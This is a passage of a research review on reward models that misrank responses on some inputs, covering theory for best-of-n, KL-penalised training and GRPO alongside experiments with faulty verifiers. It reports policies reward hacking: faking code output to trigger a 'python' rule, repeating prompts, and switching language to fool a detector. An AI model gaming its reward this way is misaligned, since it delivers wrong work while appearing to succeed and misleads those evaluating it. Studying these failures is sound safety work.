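- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained by GRPO with 17 reward models. Accuracy on the multilingual M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.
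- In *R-Align* (2026), the correlations for generative reward models were 0.366, 0.382 and 0.220 on three benchmarks. On the first of these, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict anything with.
- Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

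Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that does not penalise a misranking if the rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses, because training generally does not make such a response more likely. This change usually improved the correlation, but it remained below 0.4.

Biases that a benchmark does not test may explain some of the gap between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap". In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality.

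Even a perfect correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality would not rule out an inverted subdomain, because these studies also measure policy quality as an average. A policy could get worse on 3% of prompts and better on the rest, and both its average score and the reward model's accuracy would still look good.

### When more accurate models do worse on a subset

Research on classifiers suggests that choosing the model with the highest overall accuracy can mean choosing a worse one for some inputs. Image classifiers that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports exceptions. Among tumour classifiers trained for different lengths of time, higher accuracy on images from familiar hospitals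 often came with lower accuracy on images from a new one. Similar patterns appeared to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

A misleading feature can cause this, such as a background that appears with one class of object in the training images and with another class in the new ones. Label noise can also contribute. In another experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, which used coloured digits, adding more label noise turned the correlation from positive to negative.

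Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that a positive overall correlation can hide a large subset in which the correlation is negative. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the unfamiliar test data for examples on which the generally better models did worse. They used some of the models to choose the examples and others to measure the correlation.

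For chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 unfamiliar images. The correlation was also negative on about half of a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. In PACS, a dataset of objects in different artistic styles, the largest such subset was only 6% of the data. The correlation on the most frequently misclassified examples was close to zero, so these subsets were not simply the hardest examples.

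The same arithmetic applies to reward models, because their overall accuracy is also an average. The evidence applies less well. The search used the models' errors to choose the examples, so the subsets are not slices in the sense used here, even though the pattern held for new models. A negative correlation also does not mean that any model is worse than chance, and all the tumour classifiers stayed above chance on their subset.

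The third reason is that pretrained models may behave differently. Vision-language models without specific training for these tasks showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Reward models also start from broadly pretrained networks but are then trained on preference pairs, so it is unclear which group they resemble more. The closest parallel in the reward model results is the negative correlation for gender stereotypes across 24 models, but it disappeared among dedicated reward models.

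### Is it enough to report accuracy by domain?

Reporting accuracy by domain helps. The opposing biases on StereoSet became visible when Ghazaryan and Dönmez separated the four categories. But a domain score is also an average, so it can hide an inversion in part of the domain. A model with 90% accuracy in maths could have 30% accuracy on 14.3% of the maths pairs, which might be all the probability questions.

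Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that detects cancer well overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive subtype. Reporting results for "cancer" as a domain would not expose that failure.

The inverted slice may also be narrower than any of the benchmark's domains. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that their Skywork model did not favour lists across 512 varied prompts, but strongly favoured them on 64 requests for how-to guides. Other slices span multiple domains. In RM-Bench, for example, accuracy fell below 50% in several subjects when the worse response had the more elaborate style.

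Even two tests of the same domain can give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. On WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ only in their pronouns, it chose the female version over the male one about half the time, so WinoGender alone would have made it look unbiased.

Splitting the data further eventually leaves too few pairs to tell an inversion from chance. A tenth of RewardBench 2's precise-instruction domain, for example, is only 16 prompts.

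A domain score can also make a model look inverted when the test is the cause. INF-ORM-70B scored 70.3% overall on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgment tasks, but only 42.1% on its utilitarianism questions, where the model should score the more pleasant of two situations higher. The prompt asked whether a situation was pleasant, and the response described the situation instead of answering. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, the model's accuracy on the standard questions rose from 41.7% to 69.3%.

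## What should optimisation do where the reward is inverted?

Where a reward model is inverted, optimisation should generally make responses worse, even while average quality over all prompts improves. How much worse they get depends on which responses the policy generates and on the optimisation method, because some methods use the size of the reward margin and others use only its sign.

### The direction of change

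Consider one prompt and an idealised optimiser. The starting policy π₀ gives each response y some probability. The optimiser multiplies that probability by exp(t × r(y)), where r(y) is the reward and t is the strength of optimisation, then divides by a constant so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If q(y) is the true quality of a response, average quality under the new policy is

E_t[q] = Σ π₀(y) q(y) exp(t r(y)) / Σ π₀(y) exp(t r(y)).

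Differentiating with respect to t brings down a factor of r(y) in each sum, and the quotient rule gives

dE_t[q]/dt = E_t[q r] − E_t[q] E_t[r] = Cov_t(q, r).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for any bounded measure of behaviour. The covariance is negative when better responses tend to get below-average rewards, and average quality falls as long as the covariance stays negative.

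If every response is either good or bad, and a share g is good, the covariance is

g(1 − g) × (average reward of good responses − average reward of bad ones).

If 70% of responses are good (g = 0.7) and the margin is −1, the good share changes at a rate of g(1 − g) × (−1) = −0.21. Optimising by a small amount, t = 0.1, therefore lowers the good share by about 2.1 percentage points. A policy that almost always answers well deteriorates slowly at first, because g(1 − g) is close to zero.

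The covariance can be negative even when accuracy is above 50%, because it also depends on the sizes of the margins, which accuracy ignores. Suppose every good response scores 0, nine in ten bad responses score −0.1, and the rest score 2. The reward model ranks 90% of good-bad pairs correctly, but the average margin is −0.11, so a small amount of optimisation lowers quality. Conversely, optimisation can raise quality on an inverted slice if the few correct rankings have much larger margins than the wrong ones.

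### Why the policy's own responses matter

The covariance is an average over the responses that the policy currently writes, which may be very different from those in a benchmark. For example, RM-Bench's Hard pairs each contain a plain correct answer and an elaborate wrong one. An inversion on such pairs does harm only if the policy sometimes writes elaborate wrong answers.

Suppose a policy answers a question in three ways:

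| Response | Share of the policy's responses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 70% | 1 |
| Plain and wrong | 29% | 0 |
| Elaborate and wrong | 1% | 2 |

The reward model would score 0% on a benchmark that paired the correct answer with the elaborate wrong one. On pairs of a correct and a wrong answer sampled from the policy, its accuracy is 29/30, or 96.7%. The covariance starts at about +0.2, so optimisation at first raises the share of correct answers, which reaches 87% at t = 1.7. But the elaborate wrong answer gains probability fastest, and once it becomes more common than the plain wrong one, the covariance turns negative. At t = 5, only 32% of answers are correct.

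The reward model stayed the same, and only the mix of responses changed. Shapira and colleagues warn of this effect, in which rare responses with very high rewards reverse the direction of change under strong optimisation.

The researchers also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change in practice. For each question in which the user held a false belief, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling. As n grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on prompts where the agreeing responses had the higher average reward, and less common on prompts where the corrections did.

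The gap came from one model's responses and the best-of-n test used another model's, so a different model's responses were a good enough guide in this case. The two groups of prompts are not strictly slices, because the researchers formed them using the reward model's errors.

### Best-of-n sampling

The effect of an inverted reward is easiest to calculate exactly for best-of-n sampling. Suppose 70% of a policy's responses to a prompt are good and the reward model ranks every bad response above every good one. Best-of-n then returns a good response only if all n responses are good, which happens with probability 0.7ⁿ. If the ranking is correct, it returns a bad response only if all n are bad, which happens with probability 0.3ⁿ.

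| Responses drawn | Success with a fully reversed ranking | Success with a fully correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 91% |
| 4 | 24% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 0.33% | over 99.99% |

If the reward model's ranking is reversed on 5% of prompts and correct on the rest, drawing 16 responses and keeping the one it ranks highest raises overall success from 70% to about 95%. But the system fails almost every time on the reversed prompts.

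Most measured inversions are only partial. With two draws and pairwise accuracy a on the policy's own good-bad pairs, the chance of returning a good response is

g² + 2g(1 − g)a.

For g = 70% and a = 30%, this is 61.6%. It equals the original 70% when a = 50%, so with two draws, quality falls exactly when accuracy is below 50%.

With more draws, the top of the ranking matters most. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a curve Q(u), the average quality of responses whose reward exceeds that of a share u of the policy's responses. The expected quality of the selected response is

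V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, almost half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the ranking. The formula uses only ranks, so reversing a margin of 0.001 does as much damage as reversing a margin of 10.

In the example with three kinds of answer, the elaborate wrong answers make up that top 1%. Best-of-n succeeds 95% of the time with four responses, 85% with 16, 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. A developer who stopped testing at four responses would see no sign of the problem. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top share δ of the ranking has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of responses tested.

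Success can also fall at first and then rise as more responses are drawn. Suppose the reward model ranks 1% of responses, all correct, at the top, then the 30% that are wrong, then the remaining correct ones. It orders only 1.4% of correct-wrong pairs correctly, and success falls to 15% with 16 draws. With 256 draws it rises to 92%, because one of the top-ranked correct responses is usually among them.

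Gui and colleagues also measured the effect on real responses. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 responses per prompt and known correctness. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-ranked eighth of responses was less accurate than the policy's average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Three of these reward models lowered accuracy from the second draw onwards. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen by 17.1 percentage points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two draws and then fell 5.9 points by 32.

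By the two-draw formula, a loss on the second draw implies that the reward model misranks more than half of the good-bad pairs, with prompts weighted by how common such pairs are. These cases are therefore evidence of inversion on unedited programs, in a slice defined by the prompts alone. The risk depended on both the reward model and the language model that wrote the programs. The responses date from 2024, so newer combinations may behave differently.

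### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The policy that does so is the reweighted policy from the start of the derivation, with t = 1/β. The odds of a good response against a bad one therefore change by a factor of exp(margin/β).

If the starting odds of a good response are 7 to 3 and β = 0.5, a margin of −1 multiplies those odds by exp(−2), or 0.135. This lowers the odds from 2.33 to 0.316 and the share of good responses from 70% to 24%. A margin of +1 raises the share to 94.5%. If 5% of prompts have the negative margin and the rest have the positive one, the overall share still rises to 91%.

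The penalty limits both improvement and deterioration, but does not change the direction in which optimisation moves the good share. Halving β to 0.25 would lower the good share on the inverted prompts to 4%. Raising β to 5 would keep it at 66%, but the good share on prompts with a margin of +1 would then rise only to 74%.

The size of the margin matters here, unlike in best-of-n sampling. With β = 0.5, a margin of −0.01 lowers the share of good responses only from 70% to 69.6%.

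### How GRPO magnifies a small margin

GRPO largely removes this protection. In its basic form, each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage.
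4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The Schrödinger's cat example shows the effect of the division. Its three scores, 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, have an average of 4.537 and a standard deviation of 0.087.

| Response | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.057 | −0.65 |
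| Wrong, short | −0.067 | −0.76 |
| Wrong, long | +0.123 | +1.41 |

GRPO would push the policy towards the long wrong answer and away from the correct one. The advantages would be the same if all the gaps between scores were ten times larger or smaller. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap.

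They also work out where training settles when a question has only two possible answers. For very large groups, if the starting policy gives the higher-scoring answer with probability s, its final probability is

[1 + 2β²s + √(1 + 4β²s(1 − s))] / [2(1 + β²)].

The margin does not appear in this formula. On an inverted prompt, the higher-scoring answer is the bad one, so s = 0.3 in the running example. With β = 0.5, the bad answer's final probability is 90%, which leaves 10% for the good answer.

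| Margin | Good share at the ordinary KL-penalised optimum | Good share under GRPO with large groups |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 69.6% | 10% |
| −0.1 | 65.6% | 10% |
| −1 | 24.0% | 10% |
| −3 | 0.6% | 10% |

GRPO is much more harmful than the ordinary optimum when the reversed margin is small, but less harmful when it is very large. Part of the difference comes from GRPO's penalty term, which Vojnovic and Yun show behaves like a KL divergence with the policies swapped. They give 0.04 as the default penalty weight in Hugging Face's TRL training library. At that weight and a margin of −0.01, the share of good responses would be 64.5% at the ordinary optimum and less than 0.1% under GRPO.

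Rescaling turns a small reversed margin into a full-sized update only if that margin accounts for much of the variation in the group's scores. If scores also vary by about 1 point for reasons unrelated to quality, a reversed gap of 0.01 remains about 0.01 after rescaling. The danger is greatest when the responses would score almost equally without the feature that the reward model misjudges.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards also magnifies random noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this bound rises as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing this division raised the win rate of a policy trained on scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. The change made little difference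 in maths, where the rewards were exact marks of 0 or 1.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO that treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small reversed margin produces a small update, though still in the wrong direction. DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update.

### Verifiers that favour wrong answers

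In maths and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier that marks each response correct (1) or wrong (0). Youden's index, J, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts a larger share of wrong responses than of correct ones has a negative J.

J measures the same thing as concordance. If we count ties as half a success, as before, the verifier's pairwise accuracy on a random correct response and a random wrong one is (1 + J)/2, so a negative J means accuracy below 50%.

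Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of bad responses, p, changes under GRPO with such a verifier. In the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad response, the rate of change is

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)².

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verifier's marks. The term J/σ(p) is the average advantage of good responses minus that of bad ones. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because an update requires both good and bad responses to compare, and the other because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to change.

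Every other term is positive when both kinds of response occur, so the sign of J alone sets the direction:

- If J is positive, the share of bad responses falls towards 0.
- If J is zero, the reward gives no consistent push either way.
- If J is negative, the share of bad responses rises towards 1.

Errors that leave J positive slow training down without changing where it ends. When J is negative, training collapses, and a less misleading verifier only delays this. The equations also imply that when there are several kinds of wrong answer, the most common one gradually displaces the others.

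The bad share changes slowly when it is near 0% or 100%. With a fully reversed verifier (J = −1), it grows about 100 times faster at 30% than at 1%. A policy that is already reliable on the inverted prompts may therefore show little damage in a short training run.

A KL penalty prevents total collapse. Rad and colleagues show that the bad share then settles at a single value. When J is negative, this value lies between the starting share and 1, and it moves closer to 1 as the penalty gets weaker.

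### The Python experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They marked each program with unit tests and randomly changed some of the marks to produce a chosen value of J. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

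| J | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change matched the sign of J in every case. A verifier that accepted wrong programs only slightly more often than correct ones destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems.

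However, the collapse was faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1 the predicted push is at most about a third as strong as at J = 0.3, yet accuracy changed several times as much. One likely reason is that the training software gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write more overlong responses, which would lower J further.

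The evidence for negative J also comes from a single value. The researchers changed marks at random on all problems, whereas an inverted reward model makes systematic errors on only some of its inputs. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about direction but does not test whether damage stays within an inverted subdomain. It also does not confirm that noisy and perfect verifiers lead to the same final accuracy, because their accuracies still differed when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

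### Low average error does not guarantee a good policy

Researchers often measure the harm from a flawed reward as regret. Wen and colleagues adapt their version from earlier work, including a paper by Fluri and colleagues. They consider all policies within a fixed KL distance of the starting policy. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best of these policies and the trained policy, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. It is 0 for the best policy in this set and 1 for the worst.

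A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to a regret of 1. In the example with three kinds of answer, suppose a correct answer is truly worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward model is right on 99% of the policy's responses and 2 points too high on the other 1%, which are elaborate wrong answers, so its average error is 0.02. An optimiser with no KL limit would end up writing only elaborate wrong answers. If these had started at 0.01% of responses, the average error would have been 0.0002 and the outcome the same.

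This failure requires that the overrated response be rare in the data developers use to measure the error, and that the optimiser be free to make it common. A KL penalty limits that freedom. In the example, if the elaborate wrong answer starts at 1% of responses, it overtakes the correct one only if β is below 0.24. If it starts at 0.01%, β must be below 0.11.

Low average error limits how bad the highest-scoring response can be if the data cover every response well enough. Suppose each possible response has probability at least c in the data and the average absolute error is ε. No single error can then exceed ε/c, so the highest-scoring response is at most 2ε/c worse than the best one. A language model can produce so many texts that c is close to zero, which makes this limit almost useless in practice.

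### Assumptions that may fail

These calculations treat each prompt separately. This is exact for best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy, but training adjusts weights that all prompts share. If most prompts have correct rewards, what the policy learns from them might carry over to the inverted prompts and offset the damage. Bad behaviour learned from the inverted prompts could also spread to the others.

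Wen and colleagues found some evidence that prompts affect one another in this way. They correlated reward models' accuracy in each of five categories with the quality of the resulting policies. Under best-of-n sampling, accuracy in maths best predicted results in maths, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Under PPO, the correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy in every other category predicted the maths results better.

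The calculations with a constant margin or a constant J also assume that the reward model's errors stay the same during training. Its error rates can change even if its weights do not, because the policy begins to write different responses. Rad and colleagues note that their equation gives the direction of change only for the current value of J. Retraining the reward model on new labels could also remove an inversion or create one.

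Finally, the policy must produce both good and bad responses. In GRPO, a group in which every response has the same reward produces no update. With a fully reversed verifier and a policy that is right 70% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight contain both kinds of response. At 99%, only about 8% do. An inverted reward can't reinforce bad responses to a prompt if the policy never produces any. If the policy produces only bad responses, the inversion does no further harm, but correcting the reward would not help either.

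## What happened when models were trained on rewards that were wrong in places?

Training on a faulty reward has sometimes destroyed a model's accuracy and sometimes made almost no difference. When the reward favoured bad responses everywhere, behaviour usually collapsed, as theory predicts. Some models still learned the task when the reward favoured bad responses on only a random minority of questions, because they could learn from the other questions. But in most experiments the reward was only lenient, giving some wrong answers the same mark as correct ones but never a higher one.

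None of these experiments inverted the reward on only one recognisable subject and then measured the policy on that subject. Puri and Prakash could have run such a test with their reversed reward models, but they did not train a policy against them.

### What a lenient reward should do

Suppose a share g of a policy's responses is correct, and a lenient verifier accepts all of these plus some wrong responses, which make up a share f of the total. The covariance between correctness and reward is then

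g − g(g + f) = g(1 − g − f).

This is never negative, so optimising a lenient reward should not lower accuracy. Accuracy should rise until the verifier accepts every response, then plateau because GRPO has no differences in reward left to learn from. If 20% of responses start out correct and 10% are wrong but accepted, the idealised optimiser keeps that two-to-one ratio, and accuracy settles at 67%.

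### Trigger words in arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The answers are exact, so the researchers could start from a perfect verifier and add one error rule at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses per question. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new questions.

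| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
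| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Under all of these rules, a wrong answer could at best tie with a correct one. Random errors mostly slowed learning. The format rule did too, because the models learned to avoid the format. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" produced the expected plateau. With near misses, the verifier accepted almost every response by about step 50, so training stalled.

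The "python" rule produced a collapse, which the covariance does not predict. The result recurred across three random seeds and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

The models' outputs suggest an explanation. With "Certainly", a model put the word in front of its usual reasoning, which remained mostly correct. With "python", it instead wrote Python-like code and then made up the number that the code would have printed.

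The reward favoured the worse of these two methods, although it was not inverted between individual answers. Step-by-step reasoning was right about 20% of the time at the start, so it earned about 0.2 on average, while writing code with an invented result earned 1 every time. The covariance formula assumes that the optimiser can adjust each response separately, but a neural network also learns general habits, such as which method to use.

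This explanation also fits what happened when the rule applied only some of the time. When the rule always applied, the invented code earned a reward of 1, which reasoning never quite matched. When it applied 80% of the time, the code earned about 0.8, and reasoning could eventually earn more, since it reaches 86% or 94% accuracy with clean training. Egashira and colleagues found a long delay at this rate instead of a full collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below the clean level. At 50%, the models did not exploit the rule, and training was only slightly delayed.

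### Which triggers did harm

The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and its "conditional advantage". This is the average advantage, computed from correct marks, of the responses that contain the phrase. A negative value means that those responses tend to be worse than others to the same question. Four of the runs show the pattern:

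| Trigger | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one, "reason step by step", caused a collapse. The model learned to repeat the prompt, which contains that phrase, instead of answering. "Let me verify" was too rare for the model to pick up, and the model learned to answer correctly without it.

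The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because it pushed them towards systematic overestimates or underestimates.

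Even a very high rate of wrong rejections did not cause a collapse. One verifier used a language detector to reject every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which made the detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

### A test suite that developers actually use

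The arithmetic experiments used artificial errors, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested naturally occurring ones in a preregistered study, meaning its main analyses were fixed before the results were known. The errors came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests but fail the roughly 100 extra tests per problem in the extended version, MBPP+.

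Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO in two arms, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one and programs that passed the extra tests in the other. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps, with no KL penalty. Zhang then scored the models from both arms with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

The arm trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks. The 90% interval for this gap runs from −0.42 to 0.74, so the difference could be zero.

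This reward was lenient, not inverted. Many programs passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, but the reverse was rare. In the arms that used the extra tests, only 1.4% of rewarded programs failed the original tests.

Many of the apparent errors also came from faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, time limits and other causes, rather than from bugs in the model's programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and found real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the checking became more thorough. In two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

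### Why the audit predicted exposure but not damage

Before training, Zhang ran a static audit that took little compute. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this "leakiness" score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs later rewarded. On tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

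The audit could predict where false rewards would occur because the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Training did not noticeably increase the share of rewarded programs that were wrong. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones.

Training would have harmed the model only if wrong programs had displaced correct ones, and the reward did little to encourage this. A correct program and a wrong one that passed the tests received the same advantage. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to wrong code. But those groups contained almost no correct programs for training to make less likely.

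The policy also had no single trick to learn. One task produced 55 confirmed bugs of one persistent kind, the most of any task, and all 55 programs were different. A policy cannot repeat these programs across tasks as it can repeat the word "python".

The study does not rule out a moderate loss. Training improved both arms by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, so the leaky tests could have removed up to about a third of the improvement. On the held-out tasks that the audit flagged, the leaky arm did 1.60 points worse in the Qwen family but 1.39 points better in the DeepSeek family, so the audit did not consistently predict damage there either.

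Zhang also trained models from two families for 800 steps to see whether exploitation would grow with time. It did not grow in either family, but the data were sufficient to rule out moderate growth in only one. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn exploits that these did not.

### Can the policy find the error?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found the same contrast. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

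Some of the clearest cases involve language models used as judges. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that accepted empty phrases typically used to open a piece of reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on maths problems in ten runs with different random seeds. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty responses. The judge and the task were the same in all ten runs, so chance must have affected which policies learned the exploit.

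Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps but never exploited the other two. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues' "python" rule did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training.

These judges sometimes rejected correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones. On one maths benchmark, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A wrong answer could therefore score higher than a correct one in some pairs, even though the verifier was usually right.

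A judge that is well above chance overall can still do harm. In work by Yan and colleagues, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Other models may behave differently. When Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on data that included a few examples of cheating, two Qwen models went on to exploit the reward heavily, but Llama-3.1-8B largely did not.

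### Rewards that did favour wrong answers

A few experiments used inverted rewards, and those that inverted the reward across the whole task fit the prediction best. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, training with a slightly negative J nearly destroyed a model's programming ability. Zhou and colleagues negated the rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, that a judge used to score open-ended answers, and scores fell from 23.4 to 2.9. Leaving criteria out did much less harm.

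A sign error in OpenAI's 2019 work on GPT-2 reversed the whole reward, so it is an example of inversion and not just bias, though the inversion wasn't limited to a subdomain. OpenAI notes that flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the error also flipped the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

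Inversions on scattered questions were much less harmful to some models. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some maths questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. It learned nothing when half the questions were flipped, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

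In the Qwen model's training, the correct rewards on 60% of questions evidently outweighed the reversed rewards on the other 40%. But Lv and colleagues chose the flipped questions at random, so the model could not tell from a question whether a wrong answer would be rewarded. If the flipped questions had all been about geometry, the model might have learned to give wrong answers only in geometry, but the experiment did not test this.

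Wrong answer keys had a smaller effect than theory would suggest. Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with wrong answers that a model had given, so a correct answer earned nothing and one particular wrong answer earned 1. Accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Egashira and colleagues describe the 9.8-point drop as a smaller gain from training rather than a collapse. About 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were right, which explains at most part of the gap between theory and result.

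Egashira and colleagues also combined two of their rules so that a wrong answer could score higher than a correct one. The verifier rejected all answers in English and accepted any other answer containing "Certainly". A correct English answer therefore scored lower than a wrong answer with "Certainly" that the language detector did not recognise as English. OLMo3-7B kept producing responses that triggered this inversion and collapsed completely, although it had only plateaued with the "Certainly" rule alone. Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly".

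### Self-play

In self-play, a model writes its own training tasks and then solves them, so a wrong reward can affect later tasks as well as answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B. The model proposed a short Python program and an input, then, in a separate role, predicted what the program would print.

In the main test, the solver never saw a reference answer. It gave 16 predictions for each task, and each prediction's reward was the share of the 16 that matched it. If six predictions are correct and ten give the same wrong answer, each correct one gets a reward of 0.375 and each wrong one gets 0.625. The reward is inverted whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

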